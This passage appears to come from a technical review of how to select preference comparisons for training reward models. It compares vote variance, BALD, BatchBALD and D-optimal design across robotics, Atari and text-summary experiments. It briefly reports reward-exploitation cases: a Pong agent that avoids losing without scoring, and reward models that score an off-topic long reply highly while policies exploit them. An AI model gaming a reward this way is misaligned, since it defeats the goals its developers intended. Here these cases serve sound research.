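Simulated robots, mazes and video games make it easy to compare the scores, because each task has a true reward function that can label comparisons for free. Most of these experiments used a labeller that never makes mistakes, which should favour vote entropy over BALD.

### Selection by variance in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with a committee of three reward models. For every comparison they sent to a labeller, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips. Each committee member predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and the researchers kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the committee.

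This description does not specify whether a "prediction" is a vote or a probability. Shin and colleagues took it to mean a vote. *SURF* (2022), a later method for similar tasks, cites the same work but uses the variance of the predicted preferences p_k. A committee of three can only split its votes 3–0 or 2–1, so vote variance gives every disputed pair the same score, whether the predicted preferences are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 or 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Probability variance is about 2,000 times higher for the second set of predictions.

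Christiano and colleagues tested their variance rule against random selection, using 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with the variance rule. They called the rule a "crude approximation" and thought selection should ideally use the expected value of the information in each answer. They averaged only five runs per robotics task and three per game, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

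The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and clips from early in training do not cover the situations it reaches later. The value of a selection rule in these tasks therefore depends on which clips are available as well as on how the rule ranks them.

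### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

*PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a more efficient way to train agents from comparisons and tested it with three rules for selecting pairs: random choice, variance across three reward models, and entropy of the predicted preference. The variance and entropy rules both beat random selection at teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The labeller always picked the clip with the higher total reward, which hides much of the disadvantage of the entropy rule's tendency to select pairs with predicted preferences near 50/50.

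Three of the same researchers then addressed this weakness. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with six simulated labellers, five of them imperfect:

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
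| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, one pressing a button and the other sweeping an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues used it to compare PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, over ten runs each. Both methods selected comparisons by committee disagreement, so this experiment shows how labelling errors affect learning but not which selection rule is best.

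Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle, although Oracle never makes a mistake, possibly because Oracle has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. A reward model trained on that answer learns to exaggerate a tiny difference, whereas an answer of "equal" pulls its prediction towards 0.5. Vote entropy selects many near-ties, so results with Oracle may not carry over to labellers who can call a tie.

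### Vote variance against BALD

Shin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of two of the four scores. They used the same type of committee throughout and selected preference comparisons either by vote variance, which ranks them exactly as vote entropy does, or by BALD.

They worked offline, which means that both the clips and the data for training the policy came from existing recordings. Each experiment had four steps:

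1. Label a few random pairs of clips and train seven reward networks on them.
2. Score other pairs from the recordings and label those with the highest scores.
3. Retrain the networks and repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Use the learned reward to rate every recorded step, and train a policy on the result.

The label budgets were small. The experiment on Maze2D-Medium, in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze, started with labels for five randomly chosen comparisons and then added ten selected ones, one at a time. The experiment on HalfCheetah, a running robot, started with 50 random comparisons and then added ten selected ones in each of 15 rounds. The labeller always preferred the clip with the higher true return.

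They tested 16 datasets and averaged three runs on each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives the results for the five datasets they considered best for testing reward learning, followed by the mean of all 16. The last two columns are for dropout, a substitute for a committee that uses less compute.

| Dataset | Vote variance | BALD | Random selection | Vote variance, dropout | BALD, dropout |
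|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 93.5 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.4 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 113.7 | 100.6 | 96.1 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Flow-Merge | 89.0 | 92.1 | 110.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 105.0 | 158.8 | 79.6 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Mean of all 16 | 102.7 | 101.7 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 88.7 |

With committees, vote variance scored higher than BALD on three of these five datasets and on 10 of all 16. Shin and colleagues concluded that vote variance was the best choice, but the evidence for preferring it to BALD is weak. Their mean scores differ by one point, and four of the ten wins were by less than 2.5 points. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10–6 would occur about 45% of the time.

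In their results, vote variance beat random selection on four of the five chosen datasets, although they wrote that it did so on all five. The exception was Flow-Merge, which involves directing traffic where a highway merges. Random selection scored 110.1 on it and vote variance scored 89.0.

### Why the policy scores are hard to interpret

On many of the datasets, a policy can do well without a good reward model. Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with zero or another constant and found that performance often hardly changed. On Hopper-Medium, the policy trained on a constant reward earned a return of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. This happens because their training algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions when every reward is zero, so the policy will be good if the recorded behaviour is good.

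The five main datasets were chosen because a constant reward did substantially worse on them. Seven of vote variance's ten wins over BALD were on the other 11 datasets. Even on HalfCheetah-Random, one of the main five, a policy trained on zero reward would score about 80 on the table's scale.

The result for Kitchen-Complete, in which a robot arm operates objects such as a microwave and a kettle, is especially doubtful. BALD leads vote variance by 158.8 to 105.0 when the three runs count equally. The appendix reports the interquartile mean, which with three runs gives the middle one four times the weight of each of the others. By that measure, vote variance leads by 138.5 to 102.8. These figures are inconsistent, because three runs with a mean of 105.0 cannot have an interquartile mean above about 131 unless one of them scored below zero, and a policy that achieves nothing on this task scores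 zero. Either the two sets of figures come from different runs or one of them contains an error.

The choice of policy-training algorithm can also reverse the result. When conservative Q-learning replaced advantage-weighted regression, BALD scored 100.4 against 54.8 for vote variance on Maze2D-Umaze, and 115.4 against 33.1 on Maze2D-Medium. Selection ends before policy training begins, so a reversal this large suggests that the policy scores depend on much more than the quality of the selected comparisons.

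Shin and colleagues also measured how often the reward models picked the right clip in comparisons they had not trained on. This is a more direct test of the selection rules. After ten rounds, the accuracies with committees were:

| Task | Random selection | Vote variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 86.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Maze2D-Medium | 68.6% | 78.3% | 82.4% |
| Hopper | 92.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
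| HalfCheetah | 87.3% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Flow-Merge | 84.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Kitchen | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Mean | 86.1% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

Both rules improved on random selection by about five percentage points on average and differed from each other by only half a point. On Flow-Merge, random selection led to the best policy but the least accurate reward model. In the kitchen task, vote variance and BALD gave almost equally accurate reward models, so the 54-point gap between their policies probably had little to do with which comparisons each rule selected.

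These accuracies are good evidence that selecting comparisons by disagreement can reduce the number of labels needed when the labeller makes no mistakes. They give almost no reason to prefer vote variance to BALD, even though noise-free labels should suit vote variance. Its slight lead could easily disappear with human labels.

Committee size may matter more for vote variance than for BALD. On Hopper-Medium, the policy's return with vote variance rose from 1,025 to 1,116 when the committee grew from three members to seven, then fell to 1,100 with 14. With BALD, the returns for the same committee sizes were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. Ties between comparisons could explain this pattern, since three members can produce only two vote scores and seven can produce four. But Hopper-Medium is one of the datasets on which a constant reward works as well as the true one, so the pattern may be due to chance.

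### Dropout in place of a committee

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network each time it makes a prediction. Repeating this gives many slightly different predictions from a single network, which takes less computation than training a committee. Shin and colleagues applied dropout to the last layer and made 30 predictions for each comparison.

With dropout in place of the committee, policies averaged 87.4 using vote variance and 88.7 using BALD, both below the 92.1 from random selection. Switching to dropout lowered the mean by 13 to 15 points, whereas switching between vote variance and BALD changed it by about one point.

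The accuracy results were different. Reward models trained on comparisons selected by vote variance with dropout were 90.9% accurate on average, almost the same as with a committee. In the kitchen task they were the most accurate of all, at 99.0%, yet the policy scored only 48.5. Dropout reduced BALD's accuracy more, from a mean of 90.7% to 87.7%. On Maze2D-Umaze, BALD's accuracy fell to 75.5%, well below the 86.7% for random selection. A plausible explanation is that dropout poorly estimates how confident the predictions should be, which is information that BALD uses and vote variance ignores.

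### Labels from six people

Shin and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs of clips from the medium maze, and each rule then chose 15 of those labels for training. On this task, a policy trained on the true reward earned 134.6.

Averaged over the participants, the policies earned 119.8 with random selection, 117.3 with vote variance and 116.8 with BALD. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels, the results were 122.5, 122.6 and 103.6 respectively, so vote variance led random selection by only 0.1.

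They suggest that there were too few comparisons to select from. This is reasonable, since a rule that has to take 15 pairs out of 100 cannot be very selective, and the simulated experiments drew on far larger sets of recordings. It also means the test does not show whether either rule reduces the number of labels needed when people answer.

### Changing the score and the committee separately

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares three scores across five ways of producing a committee. Its design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier experiments. It covers 12 datasets with 12 runs on each, and measures the reward model's log-likelihood on 3,000 test comparisons instead of a policy's return. It selects one comparison at a time, so near-duplicates within a batch cannot affect the result. Each run starts with eight labeled comparisons and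 adds 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of its simulated labeller. In one passage, the labeller always picks the clip with the higher return. In the more detailed description of the experiments, it picks with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 5% to 15% of its answers wrong. If the detailed description is right, these labels are closer to human ones than the labels Shin and colleagues used.

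PreferenceEKF, the method that the paper introduces, describes variation in a neural network with only 200 numbers. It keeps a normal distribution over those numbers and updates it after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing estimate. It can then draw as many committee members as it needs, and the main experiments use 100. The alternatives are:

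- five separately trained networks
- dropout
- the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples of the network's last layer.

The next table shows BALD's gain over random selection for each type of committee. The gain is the difference in the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve, and this area is larger when a reward model improves sooner.

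| Committee | Gain from BALD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Of the three scores, only BALD roughly matched or beat random selection with all five types of committee. The other two, vote variance (the variance of the predicted label) and the entropy of the mean prediction, gave no advantage over random selection for PreferenceEKF or MCMC, the two methods that learned best overall. The researchers rank BALD first, vote variance second and entropy third.

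This is the order that the formulas predict for noisy labels, and it is the best evidence from control tasks that BALD is the safer choice. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, vote variance did very badly with PreferenceEKF on two datasets, a robot hand twirling a pen and a large maze, and the researchers attribute its poor average to these. Second, with only five networks and 150,000 candidates, thousands of pairs could tie for the highest vote variance, so many selections may have depended on the tie-breaking rule. Ties are a much smaller problem for PreferenceEKF, which uses 100 members.

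The type of committee mattered more than the selection rule in most cases. With BALD selecting the comparisons, PreferenceEKF beat the five separate networks by 0.05 on the same measure, the Laplace approximation by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25. It remained ahead when every method used only five members, so its larger number of samples does not fully explain its lead. PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from active selection, and its advantage came from learning more from each label, including those chosen at random.

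The researchers trained policies on the rewards from each of the five methods. The policies performed about equally well, so better log-likelihood did not lead to better behaviour.

The researchers also tested the methods on recordings from real robot arms doing three manipulation tasks. They paired successful attempts with failed ones and labelled the success as preferred. PreferenceEKF and MCMC again learned best. This extends the comparison of committees to real robots but does not show which score works best there.

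### Changing the candidates

The selection rule can only choose from the pairs it receives. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, changed how those pairs reach the rule as well as the rule itself. Their method builds on PEBBLE and has three parts:

1. **Relevant clips.** DUO calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored recording. It discards recordings with a below-average log-likelihood and samples the others more often the further they are above it. This concentrates labels on behaviour that the agent still produces.
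2. **Uncertain comparisons.** DUO removes every pair on which the committee is unanimous. It ranks the remaining pairs by the highest p_k minus the lowest.
3. **Varied batches.** DUO represents each pair by the predicted reward differences at successive steps, groups similar pairs with k-means clustering and keeps the pair closest to the centre of each group.

With a committee of three, the second part first keeps only the pairs that split the vote 2–1, which have the highest vote entropy. It then uses the range of the predicted probabilities to separate near-ties from serious conflicts. For example, predicted preferences of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 have a range of 0.02, while 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 have a range of 0.90.

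With only three members, this range is almost equivalent to probability variance as a score. The variance always lies between 1/6 and 2/9 of the squared range, so the two scores can rank two comparisons differently only if their ranges differ by less than about 15%. In a bigger committee, the range would depend only on the two most extreme members and could differ much more from the variance.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four later methods on three walking or running tasks and four tasks with a robot arm, over five runs. DUO did better than the other methods on most tasks but finished slightly behind QPA on a running task. All the methods reached similar success rates at opening a door, but DUO needed only about 2,760 labels, while the others used almost their whole budgets. *SURF*, which DUO outperformed, ranks pairs by probability variance across three committee members,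 so DUO's advantage over it is unlikely to come from the formula for disagreement.

The timing of the labels explains part of the improvement. DUO's clustering often leaves fewer pairs than a full batch, so its labels last longer into training. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' labels over a similar period on the four-legged robot, those methods all improved, though DUO still did best. This fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that an agent needs new labels as its behaviour changes.

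Removing any one of DUO's three parts worsened performance. This supports using some measure of disagreement, but the experiment did not replace the range with BALD or vote entropy while keeping the rest of the method fixed. In tests with imperfect labellers based on those in B-Pref, DUO outperformed nearly all the other methods, but fell slightly behind QPA when the labeller sometimes gave wrong answers.

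Feng and colleagues also had one person teach the four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg, using 150 comparisons with DUO and 150 with PEBBLE. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. DUO can therefore work with human answers, at least from a single teacher who already knows the task, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from the way it measures disagreement.

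## Experiments on fixed pools of text comparisons

Researchers can test selection rules without hiring annotators by taking a fixed pool of comparisons that people have already labelled, hiding the labels, and revealing them only for the comparisons a rule selects. These labels contain the noise of human answers, which most of the control experiments lacked. In the first two studies of this kind, selecting comparisons of Reddit summaries by disagreement worked no better than picking them at random. The second study traced part of the poor result to batches full of similar comparisons.

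### The first test found no gain

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used 92,858 comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Their language model was small by current standards, with 417 million parameters. For each committee member, they copied the model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one and fine-tuned the whole network. They also randomly weighted each comparison 2 or 0 for each member, so every member learned from a different half of the labels.

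To choose each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that the rule ranked highest, up to a total of 4,096. They compared random selection with three rules:

- **Probability variance** picks the comparison with the highest variance of p_k.
- **Thompson sampling** picks a committee member at random, then the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.
- **Uncertainty sampling** picks the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.

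Over five runs, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

The experiment could have missed a small gain. A model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with people on only 61.8% (±3 percentage points) of the Reddit test comparisons, about 12 points better than guessing. A moderate saving in labels could therefore easily have changed accuracy by less than the margin of error.

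### Whether disagreement tracked errors

Gleave and Irving then tested whether a committee's members disagree most where its predictions are least accurate, as they should if disagreement is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They used that model to generate labels for a new committee, and measured how far the committee's predictions were from that model's probabilities.

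The rank correlation between probability variance and error was only 0.25 with three committee members and 0.36 with 42. The committee's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ.

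The low correlation is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. Disagreement predicts the typical size of an error, but the actual error on any one comparison depends partly on chance. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and that a perfect committee's standard deviation is twice as large for half the comparisons as for the other half. The rank correlation would then be only 0.18 with three members and 0.31 with 42. The correlation would be higher if disagreement varied more across the pool, but 0.36 does not by itself prove that the committee was poor.

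Similarity among committee members is also harmless if it shrinks all disagreement by the same factor. Halving every member's deviation from the mean prediction, for example, would divide every probability variance by four and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking gets worse when members share a mistake, because they then agree on a comparison they all get wrong.

### How shared pretraining reduces disagreement

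Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how pretraining affects disagreement between reward models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On responses chosen for their high predicted reward, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run. When two models from different runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Larger models showed the same pattern.

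Separate pretraining did not remove every shared mistake. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. A committee like this would leave such replies unlabelled under any measure of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues studied how to stop language models from exploiting reward models, so they did not test whether the more varied committees select better comparisons.

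Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how quickly shared training reduces disagreement. They trained small models to predict text one character at a time, and split each training run into several copies at different points. If the copies share a fraction f of their training, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with fully independent models, is approximately

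0.857 × f^0.445.

Models that split halfway through training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and by extrapolation those that split with a tenth of training left would lose about 82%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training small additions to a model's weights, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Using a penalty to force the models apart increased disagreement, but mostly by making each model worse. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes a similar trade-off for fine-tuned language models, where adding enough parameter noise to create variety also hurts accuracy.

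These measurements are of text prediction, and the loss of disagreement could differ for reward models. They also do not show whether the remaining disagreement ranks comparisons well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, among larger public models, disagreement between separately trained models predicted their errors better than a single model's entropy did.

Pretraining several large models just to form a committee is rarely affordable. Fine-tuning reward models from different developers' open-weight models, whose pretraining already differs, would be cheaper. In practice, researchers have moved towards committees whose members share more of their parameters. Melikidze and colleagues use a committee of small networks whose inputs are the same features from one frozen language model.

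### BALD on the same summaries

Melo and colleagues also tested this kind of committee on the Reddit dataset. They ran each text once through a frozen language model with seven billion parameters, saved its features, and trained several small networks on them, so the committee members shared even more than Gleave and Irving's did. The team selected labels in batches of 320, up to about 24,000, and retrained the committee from scratch after each batch.

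BALD did no better than random selection on the Reddit test set but did better than random on the news summaries, even though all the training labels came from Reddit. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters improved the reward model but did not help BALD on Reddit, so a weak language model does not explain the failure.

Melo and colleagues call BALD equivalent to the rule that Gleave and Irving used. That rule was probability variance, which can rank comparisons differently from BALD when the committee predicts a strong preference. The difference probably mattered little here, because a calibrated model that is right 62% of the time is typically about 62% confident. At a mean prediction of 62%, BALD gives a comparison only 6% more weight, relative to its probability variance, than it does at 50%.

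A clearer problem was that BALD repeated prompts within batches. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. A random batch of 320 would contain about 99% distinct prompts if each of the pool's roughly 14,000 distinct prompts appeared equally often.

Repetition among the selected comparisons explains Gleave and Irving's result less well. They chose each comparison from a new random set of 16, so they selected roughly the top 6% of the pool. Choosing the top 320 from about 92,000 selects the top 0.35%, where many comparisons are likely to be similar.

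### Why the highest scores repeat each other

Comparisons often score highly for the same reason. If the committee's models disagree about whether people prefer short summaries, every pair of a short and a long summary may get a high score. An answer on one pair would lower the scores of the other pairs, but the program calculates every score before collecting any answers.

A committee of four gives a small example. Its predicted preferences for three comparisons are:

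| Comparison | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.495 |
| X′, a near-copy of X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.495 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.368 |

With a budget of two labels, BALD picks X and X′, whose scores add up to 0.989 nats. The two labels together provide only 0.610 nats, because the first mostly settles which half of the committee is right. Labels for X and Y provide 0.863 nats, because Y splits the committee differently and its label adds its full 0.368 nats.

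Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, proposed scoring the whole batch at once by the mutual information between all its answers and the model's parameters:

BatchBALD = H(y₁, …, y_b) − the sum over the batch of the mean h(p_k).

The first term is the joint entropy of the answers, which is lower when they are likely to match. Searching every possible batch would take too long, so the algorithm builds a batch by repeatedly adding the comparison that raises the joint score most. This greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

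The BatchBALD paper tested how BALD and BatchBALD handle near-duplicates, using images of handwritten digits. With three slightly different copies of each image in the pool and ten labels selected at a time, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the original dataset without copies, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 for BALD.

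A batch of ten yes-or-no comparisons has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a batch of 320 has about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so the program has to estimate the joint entropy of larger batches from a sample. For this reason, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) propose a faster approximation in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*.

A small committee also limits how much BatchBALD can learn, however fast the computation. The answers can reveal at most which member is right, which is ln K nats of information for K equally weighted members. With 20 members the limit is 3.0 nats, and five well-chosen comparisons with reliable answers could reach it. BatchBALD would then give every remaining comparison a gain of zero, so sampling errors or tie-breaking would determine the other 315 places in a batch of 320.

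### Choosing at random, in proportion to the score

A simpler remedy is to treat the scores as rough guesses about what they will be once some of the batch has labels. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, found that the ranking of scores changes as labels arrive, especially among the most informative examples. They therefore sample the batch at random and favour high scores in one of three ways:

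- **PowerBALD** makes the probability of selection proportional to the score raised to a power β.
- **SoftmaxBALD** makes it proportional to e^(β × score).
- **SoftRankBALD** uses only the position in the ranking, with probability proportional to rank^(−β).

At β = 0, each method selects at random, and as β increases, it comes closer to taking the top of the list. On the digits with copies, PowerBALD and SoftRankBALD almost matched BatchBALD and took far less time. Random sampling took 0.2 seconds to select 500 images from a pool of 10,000, while BatchBALD took more than eight hours.

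*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) compares PowerBALD and BatchBALD on other classification problems. With batches of ten, PowerBALD was more accurate in six of eleven tests and BatchBALD in five. The difference was less than 1.5 percentage points in eight of the tests. PowerBALD's random sampling therefore seems to lose little accuracy even at batch sizes that BatchBALD can handle.

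### BAL-PM adds a reward for new prompts

Random sampling spreads a batch out without measuring whether two comparisons are alike. Melo and colleagues instead add a term to BALD that favours prompts unlike those already selected. Their method is called BAL-PM, for Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling, and scores a comparison with prompt x as

BALD + β × (estimated entropy of the selected prompts if x joins them).

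Here entropy measures how widely the prompts spread through the language model's feature space. Leaving out constants, and using the settings from their experiments, the score becomes

BALD + 0.01 × [ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is larger for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

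The batch fills up as follows:

1. Calculate BALD and D(x) for every comparison in the pool.
2. Select the comparison with the highest total score.
3. Add one to n(x) for every nearby prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then collect the labels and retrain the committee.

Only the count changes within a batch, so this takes little compute. The first neighbour selected lowers a comparison's score by 0.01 nats, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. A near-copy can therefore still enter the batch if its BALD score is far enough above those of the other candidates.

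BAL-PM reached the same log-likelihood as random selection with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit test set and 68% fewer on the news summaries. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on all 92,858. The saving on Reddit was 31% to 33% with the two larger language models. For almost all of training, every prompt in a batch was different. BAL-PM outperformed PowerBALD, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD on both test sets.

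Removing either the entropy term or the BALD term made BAL-PM worse. Without the entropy term it is plain BALD, and without the BALD term it chooses varied prompts but doesn't account for what the committee has yet to learn. The committee members shared all their features and their disagreement still helped, which is evidence against the idea that committees built on one language model are too alike to be useful.

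Another ablation replaced BALD with the entropy of the mean prediction and kept the term for new prompts. This version measures total uncertainty, including the noise in people's answers, and it needed many more labels than BAL-PM. The test used human labels and isolated the effect of the score, because the pool, the committee and the method of building batches stayed the same. The result supports subtracting the members' own entropies, as BALD does, on data where people often disagree.

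Melo and colleagues used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training, and chose the settings for BAL-PM and its rivals on validation data. Every method had the same help, so the ranking is fair, but a developer starting without labels would have to buy some for this purpose, which would reduce the overall percentage saved. They measured log-likelihood and did not train a language model on the resulting rewards. They also warn that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts, which may lie far from everything else in the feature space.

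### D-optimal design

Another way to avoid repetition is to choose the batch that gives the most precise estimate of a linear reward model's weights. G-optimal design, described earlier, limits the widest confidence interval for any comparison, while D-optimal design reduces overall uncertainty about the weights.

The derivation starts from the same information matrix H, which adds up p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the comparisons in a batch, where z is the difference between two responses' features:

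1. If these were the only labels, the estimated weights θ would have a covariance of about H⁻¹.
2. The plausible values of θ then form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(H).
3. The smallest ellipsoid therefore comes from the batch with the largest determinant, so the D-optimal score is det(H).

Shen and colleagues apply this to a neural reward model, using the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features. They also test a past-aware version that adds the information from earlier labels, H_past, before taking the determinant.

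The past-aware version is closely related to BALD. If the remaining uncertainty about θ follows a normal distribution, its entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. A new batch therefore reduces the entropy by approximately

½ ln [det(H_past + H) / det(H_past)].

BatchBALD measures this reduction. For a single comparison, the expression simplifies to ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH_past⁻¹z). Since zᵀH_past⁻¹z is the logit variance, this is the same approximation to BALD from the section on how the scores rank comparisons.

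The determinant also accounts for overlap between comparisons. Suppose there are two features, H_past is the identity matrix, and every predicted preference is 0.5. A comparison with z = (2, 0) raises the determinant from 1 to 2, and one with z = (0, 1.8) raises it to 1.81. Two copies of the first comparison raise it only to 3, while one of each raises it to 3.62.

Finding the best batch exactly would again mean searching a huge number of combinations. Shen and colleagues start from the information matrix M of all the candidates and calculate how much the determinant would change if each one counted slightly less. This ranks comparisons by

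p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z.

The shortcut scores each comparison separately, so it no longer checks directly whether two comparisons in a batch overlap. It discourages repetition indirectly, because many similar candidates make M larger in their direction, which lowers all their scores. The formula is twice the small-disagreement approximation to BALD, computed with the covariance that would remain after people had labelled every candidate.

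All of this treats the features as fixed, although the network learns them from the same labels. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

### Eight rules on the same pools

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They trained a small reward network on features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. They ran each experiment five times.

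Besides random selection, BatchBALD and the two D-optimal rules, they tested these four:

- **Entropy** picks comparisons with predicted preferences close to 50%.
- **Maximum difference** picks the largest predicted reward differences.
- **Design matrix** maximises det(Σ zzᵀ), which is the D-optimal score without the weight p(1 − p).
- **Coreset** looks for a small set of comparisons that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

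Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by either D-optimal rule ranked responses more accurately than those trained with the other rules, and picked better responses from sets of 500. Their results also varied less from run to run. Both D-optimal rules outperformed the others at batch sizes of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000, and did best with the smaller batches. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the reward network's layers made little difference.

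BatchBALD's poor result is weak evidence about BALD as a score. The model changed along with the selection rule, because BatchBALD needs a Bayesian network that produces many different predictions, while D-optimal design uses the last layer of a single network. Even the smallest batch was more than ten times the size BatchBALD can normally handle, which is five to ten examples. Shen and colleagues also suggest that modelling uncertainty in every layer may make BatchBALD less stable.

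The comparison between D-optimal design and the design-matrix rule is more useful, because it is the closest this study comes to comparing BALD with logit variance. Both rules use the same features and a determinant, but only D-optimal design gives less weight to one-sided comparisons. BALD differs from logit variance in the same way when committee members nearly agree. D-optimal design's lead therefore supports weighting by p(1 − p). *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, noting that designs without this weight are not guaranteed to be optimal for preference labels.

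Conversely, the entropy rule favours uncertain outcomes but ignores how different the two responses are, and so how much the model would learn from comparing them. In the two-dimensional simulation described earlier, D-optimal design often compared several points with the same reference point, which helped place them all on one scale.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This improved results in most cases, with the largest gains for the entropy rule. Such comparisons may work less well with people. A reward model can score any two responses on the same scale, but a person may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than good legal advice.

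*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows another problem with simulated labels. Biases in an AI judge that would cancel out in a random sample can remain under active selection. For example, a judge might overrate long answers on some topics and underrate them on others. If a rule selected comparisons mostly from one of those topics, the reward model would learn a consistent bias. Shen and colleagues could not have detected this, because they also used a reward model as their standard of quality.

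### Separating the score from the committee and the batch

Many of these experiments changed more than one part of the method. The table lists the comparisons that best isolate a single part. It also includes the comparison of D-optimal design with BatchBALD, although those methods differ in more than one part.

| Rules compared | What differed | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| BALD or entropy of the mean prediction, both with the new-prompt term | Score | BALD |
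| D-optimal design with or without p(1 − p) | Score | With |
| BALD with or without the new-prompt term | Batch | With |
| D-optimal design or BatchBALD | Score, model and batch method | D-optimal design |

The two tests of BALD agree with the theory for noisy answers, which favours BALD over rules that either select comparisons with near-even predicted preferences or ignore how one-sided a comparison is. None of the three main studies tested vote entropy, so they do not show how it compares with BALD.

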